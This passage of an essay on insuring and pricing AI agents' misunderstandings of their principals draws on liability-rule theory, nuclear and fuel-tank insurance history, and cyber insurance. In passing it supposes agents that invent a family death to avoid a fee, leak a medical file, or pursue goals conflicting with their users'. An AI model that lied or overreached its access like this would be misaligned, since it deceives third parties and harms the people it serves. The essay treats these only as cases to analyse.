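| An agent buys road shoes for a runner who meant trail shoes | Pays only if the agreed test counts this as an error | Nothing | Nothing |

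Nearly all of this cover is for malfunction, false output and security failures. In the last row's case, the agent worked properly, its statements were true and there was no security breach, so the runner's best chance of a remedy is still the shop's returns policy.

These interpretations are based on descriptions, and an insurer may be stricter or more generous when deciding a claim. Reuters notes that relatively little claims data exists on losses from AI, so payouts don't yet offer much guidance on what the wording means.

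A company whose agent works for clients may be better covered. Suppose a travel company's agent books a client on a connection with one hour to clear customs, and the client misses the second flight and sues. An employee could have made the same mistake, and the company's professional liability policy would probably have covered it. National Law Review, writing about healthcare, argues that a familiar kind of claim should remain covered when AI is involved, unless the policy specifically excludes it. By that reasoning, old policies that never mention AI may already cover intent gaps where a client could reasonably have expected better. If the travel company's next renewal includes an exclusion like Hamilton's, the company will lose that cover, and a new policy that pays only for malfunctions won't replace it.

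## Where compensation cannot replace prevention

Even a policy that covered every intent gap would only pay out after the harm was done. That is usually enough for a wasted plane ticket. But if an agent sends a sales manager's medical file to her colleagues, she would probably prefer that the leak had never happened to receiving a cheque. The proposal to price the gap rather than engineer it away therefore depends on which losses money can make good. Pricing and engineering may not be alternatives, though, since a price can give someone a reason to build a better agent.

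### Rights with a price and rights without one

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) sorts rights by what someone has to do to override them. Under a property rule, anyone who wants what you have must buy it from you at a price you accept. Under a liability rule, they can take or destroy it without your consent, as long as they pay a value that a court or another public body sets. Some rights are inalienable, which means the holder can't sell them.

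The law often uses liability rules where bargaining would be too expensive. If a property rule protected people from accidental injury, a driver would have to negotiate beforehand with everyone on the road for the right to injure them. Nobody could drive on those terms, so courts set compensation after an accident.

When an agent overrides what its principal wanted, insurance for the intent gap pays her a sum that she didn't choose and that may be too small. In a similar example from Calabresi and Melamed, a landowner says his plot is worth 12,000 dollars to him, although his neighbours sold identical ones for 10,000. Nobody can tell whether he is bluffing or is attached to the place, so if the government takes the land, it pays what the land is worth "objectively".

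A liability rule works fairly well for a wrong booking, because 400 dollars buys another ticket, but poorly for a leaked medical record. No payment makes colleagues forget a diagnosis, and two patients with the same illness may care very differently about keeping it secret. Liability rules are also usually meant for cases where getting consent beforehand is impractical, and here the agent can ask before it sends the file. If a question costs 3 dollars' worth of the manager's time, she can reasonably require the agent to get her approval first.

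Suppose a pharmacy's AI purchasing agent substitutes a drug, and a patient with an allergy dies. A court will put a value on the death, because otherwise the family would get nothing. Paying that sum doesn't entitle anyone to kill a patient, and criminal law punishes deliberate killing.

Some acts are unacceptable to the principal at any price. In an earlier example, an agent invents a death in the manager's family to avoid a change fee. If the fee was 150 dollars, a claims adjuster would find that the manager gained 150 dollars. Calabresi and Melamed discuss a related harm, which they call a moralism. Someone may suffer from knowing that other people sell their kidneys or sell themselves into slavery, but there is no acceptable way to measure that suffering in money, so the state must either ignore it or forbid the sale. Whoever configures the agent faces a similar choice between ignoring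 the principal's objection to lying and forbidding the agent to lie.

### Four limits, and how far the replies go

Compensation cannot undo some harms, such as a patient's death or the leak of a medical record. The best argument for relying on it anyway is that societies accept irreversible risks every day, including road traffic, and use money to support victims and to make the people who create the risk more careful. But payment encourages care only if it reflects the full harm. A company that owes each patient 20 dollars for a leak has little reason to protect the files. Even a perfect incentive leaves some victims with losses that money doesn't repair, which is a reason to deny an agent access to records it doesn't need.

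**Harm to people outside the contract.** The people who lost their places in the gym class had no agreement with the agent's user or with an insurer. In the model in *Delegation Rights*, an agent's provider receives only part of the benefit when it makes the agent safer for platforms and bystanders, so it invests too little in safety. The obvious remedy is to make somebody liable and require them to carry insurance. Liability is essential because a company that owes bystanders nothing has no liability to them to insure, so its premium won't reflect their losses. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, criticises a California working group's draft report for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

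Insurance matters because a company can owe more than it has. Suppose a small firm with 1 million dollars in assets runs an agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing 100 million dollars of harm. The expected harm is 100,000 dollars a year, but the firm can't lose more than its 1 million, so its own expected loss is only 1,000 dollars. A 5,000-dollar safeguard that halves the risk would prevent 50,000 dollars of expected harm but save the firm only 500, so the firm won't buy it. If the law requires 100 million dollars of cover and the premium reflects the risk, the safeguard cuts the premium by about 50,000 dollars, which gives the firm a reason to buy it.

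Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, reach the same conclusion about underground fuel tanks. Fines deter small firms less because they can escape them by going bankrupt, but insurance can still give them a reason to be careful. Outsiders also have one advantage over principals when they claim, because they have to prove what the agent did to them and why someone is liable, but usually not what its principal wanted. The reply is weaker for small, scattered harms. If an agent costs ten thousand strangers 5 dollars each, hardly any will sue.

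Compensation cannot replace prevention when losses are larger than anyone can pay. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. Gabriel Weil argues in the magazine Noema that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

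Weil's answer is punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends expanding them to deal with uninsurable catastrophes, and suggests that insurers may have to cover liability for "near misses". Suppose an agent's failure costs 1 million dollars, and failures of that kind have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 10 billion dollars of harm that nobody could pay for. The expected unpaid harm is 10 million dollars, so a court could charge the developer a total of 11 million. The developer would then pay while it is still solvent. But the court has to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and if the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the right total is 2 million. A catastrophe may also happen with no earlier, smaller failure for a court to penalize.

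State backing is the other answer. The Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, combines private insurance with a second layer of cover. Since a 1975 amendment, every operator has had to contribute to that layer after a major accident at any plant. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar federal backstop for AI losses that hit many companies at once. A backstop would get victims paid, but companies that expect a public rescue may have less incentive to prevent the loss. Trout notes that sharing the cost after an accident wasn't enough to make nuclear operators police one another. Only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 did they set up their own insurer, start paying premiums in advance and create an effective safety body.

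**Intent about something other than money.** A charity's director may never want an agent to write to bereaved donors. She and the provider could agree that the provider owes 10,000 dollars for every such letter, so that a court wouldn't have to value anyone's distress. But they can't agree on a sum for a wish she hasn't stated, and such a wish falls in the intent gap. If nearly everyone shares the wish, as with the objection to inventing a death, the developer can train all its agents to respect it. If it is specific to her, she has to rely on the agent's judgment or on its having no access to the donors' addresses.

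### Who buys the safeguard

Pricing and engineering can sometimes be used together. Suppose a travel company's AI agents cause expected losses of 20,000 dollars a year. An automatic check of visas and connection times would cost 5,000 dollars a year and reduce the expected losses by 8,000, so it is worth having. Whether the company buys it depends on the insurance contract.

| Arrangement | Cost of the check | What the company saves | Does it buy? |
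|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 5,000 | 8,000 in losses | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | 5,000 | Nothing | No |
| 80 per cent cover, flat premium | 5,000 | 1,600 in losses | No |
| Full cover, premium reflects the check | 5,000 | 8,000 in premium | Yes |

With full cover at a flat premium, the insurer gets the whole 8,000-dollar saving, so it could buy the check itself or refuse to cover a company without one. But competition can make buying the check unprofitable. Suppose the check costs 15,000 dollars once and lasts three years. The insurer pays for it and saves 8,000 dollars in the first year. If a rival then wins the safer company's business with a lower premium, the first insurer has lost 7,000 dollars. Trout reports that the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make this objection to relying on insurers for safety.

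A premium discount for the check solves the problem if it is more than 5,000 dollars, or five-eighths of what the insurer saves. But the first and last rows of the table give the same result, so accurate pricing here only restores the incentive that full cover had removed. Insurance makes the company safer than it would be uninsured only if something else was wrong, for example if the company could have escaped part of the loss through bankruptcy or did not know that the check existed.

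### Insurers as private regulators

The clearest measurement comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, US regulations required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, with at least 1 million dollars of cover per occurrence. Michigan and several neighbouring states set up funds that charged every station the same, no matter how leaky its tanks were. Michigan's fund became insolvent, and the state closed it in the mid-1990s. Owners then turned to private insurers, who charged less for safer equipment. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that the share of Michigan's tanks with leaks then fell by more than 20 per cent relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. That amounted to more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about 400 million dollars in cleanup costs.

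This is strong evidence that a premium tied to risk works better than a flat one (see the last three rows of the table). It doesn't show that insurance works better than no insurance, because all the stations were insured.

Boiler insurance went further and made inspection the main product. HSB, which now sells AI liability cover to small businesses, began in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. In the 1850s, American boilers exploded almost once every four days. Around the company's fiftieth anniversary, Fitch reported in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspection took about half of all premium income. Inspectors had found nearly 1.7 million defects in ten years, somewhat more than a tenth of them dangerous. Fitch observed that a manufacturer is better off if an explosion never happens than if an insurer pays for it.

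The inspections very probably prevented disasters, but the national figures don't prove it. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in March 1881 that 170 boilers had exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people. That was fourteen years after the company's founding, and the rate was nearly twice that of the 1850s. The country had many more boilers by then, and plenty of them were uninsured, so the totals can't show how often insured boilers exploded. Fitch also describes a government success with railway locomotives, which had a terrible record and were mostly uninsured. Their explosions seemed to decline after a federal commission began to control how railways designed and inspected their boilers.

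Fire insurers helped write fire-safety rules for everyone. CSIS recounts that underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that state and local governments still adopt model codes from private bodies like it. Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code. They have reason to care about whole neighbourhoods because a fireproof house also protects the house next door, which the same company may insure. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged building in brick. These histories are plausible, but they don't separate the insurers' influence from that of better materials and fire brigades.

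Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, compare a premium that varies with risk to a tax on risky behaviour. The insurer sets a discount for a particular safeguard, and customers who can install it cheaply do so, without the insurer having to decide whether every customer needs it.

Cyber insurance is the main counterexample, and the closest to AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that it did little to reduce customers' exposure. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that recorded whether a company had encryption, for example, but often missed how the company had set it up. They mostly based premiums on revenue or industry, so a careful company often got no discount. They hesitated to inspect more closely because they feared losing customers to less demanding rivals. After a breach, the lawyers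 they supplied sometimes kept investigators' findings off the record, which reduced the risk of a lawsuit but made it harder to learn which safeguards worked.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second login step. He adds that testing a live AI system is far cheaper than testing a nuclear plant. Trout now works for an AI insurer, but he did this research before joining and without its funding. Even on his own analysis, insurance is unlikely to do much to prevent everyday agent errors. He finds that insurers work hardest at prevention when a single policy could cost them a very large sum, and do least about small, frequent losses among consumers and small businesses, because supervising each customer costs too much. An insurer could therefore easily cover a wrong booking but would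 have little reason to do more than pay the claim.

### Whether an insurer can grade an instruction

An inspector can see whether a fuel tank has a double wall, but can't see whether an instruction is good, because that depends on how well it matches what the writer has in mind. Length is a poor guide to quality. If an insurer gave a discount for filling in every field on a form, some travellers would write "no restrictions" in all of them just to get the discount.

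An insurer could test a request instead of reading it, by giving it to an agent twenty times in a simulation and comparing the bookings. If half the runs rebook the March trip and half the April one, the request is ambiguous, and the insurer can charge more or require a clearer one. But if the request doesn't mention that the traveller refuses to change planes in Chicago, all twenty runs may choose the same flight through Chicago, and the request will pass the test. The test misses such omissions, and agents seldom ask about them.

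The agent's setup is much easier to inspect. An insurer can check whether the agent has a spending cap, can open medical files, and asks before buying anything non-refundable. It can also plant a visa problem in a test request and see how the agent handles it. Insurers could therefore use premiums to reward companies for safer agents far more reliably than to reward principals for better briefings. Safer agents may be the better target anyway, since a spending cap protects a principal even when there are requirements she never thought to mention. The insurer still has to check that the cap works, or it will repeat the mistake of the cyber questionnaires.

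### What a price permits

The argument for accepting some misunderstandings and paying for the harm they cause is that all delegation already works this way. Clients don't ask a law firm to prove that its junior lawyers will never misunderstand them, and an employer who waited for an assistant who never misunderstood instructions would never hire anyone. If preventing the last few wrong bookings would cost a travel company more than refunding them, it should refund them.

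Law firms insure against junior lawyers' mistakes, but they also train those lawyers, check their work and dismiss the careless ones. The insurance covers the mistakes that get past these precautions. The example of human delegation therefore supports pricing the risk of misunderstandings that remain after engineers have worked to prevent them, which is a more modest claim than saying insurance can replace that work.

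The opposing worry is that an insured company will treat the problem as solved while it gets worse. Suppose that each year agents misread half as many requests, but their principals trust them with three times as much money. The expected loss then rises by half every year, and after five years it is about 7.6 times as large, even though the agents have become far more accurate. An insurer that updates its prices would raise the premium in proportion, which would warn the company.

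The premium reflects only losses that the policy covers. With a policy limit of 50 million dollars, the premium is the same whether the worst case would cost 100 million or 100 billion. The premium also leaves out harm to people who never sue. These omissions matter more as agents gain power, because an agent with more reach can do more damage by violating a requirement that nobody stated. Weil and colleagues also expect errors from lack of ability to become rarer, while harm from agents whose goals conflict with their users' may increase. Such a conflict isn't an intent gap, but one policy may cover both, and the insurer could learn little about conflicting goals from a fall in botched bookings.

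The worry is therefore weak for an agent that books trips under a spending cap and strong for one that can reach a hospital's records or a power company's controls. In the second case, somebody has to decide before any claim arises how much risk is acceptable. CSIS concedes that leaving this decision to insurers is uncomfortable, since they answer to neither voters nor bystanders. But it argues that legislation is often too slow and that underwriters were the only regulators who kept up with cyber risk. Schwarcz and Wolff draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They think lawmakers could have required companies to report cyber incidents twenty years earlier if they hadn't assumed that insurers would collect the data.
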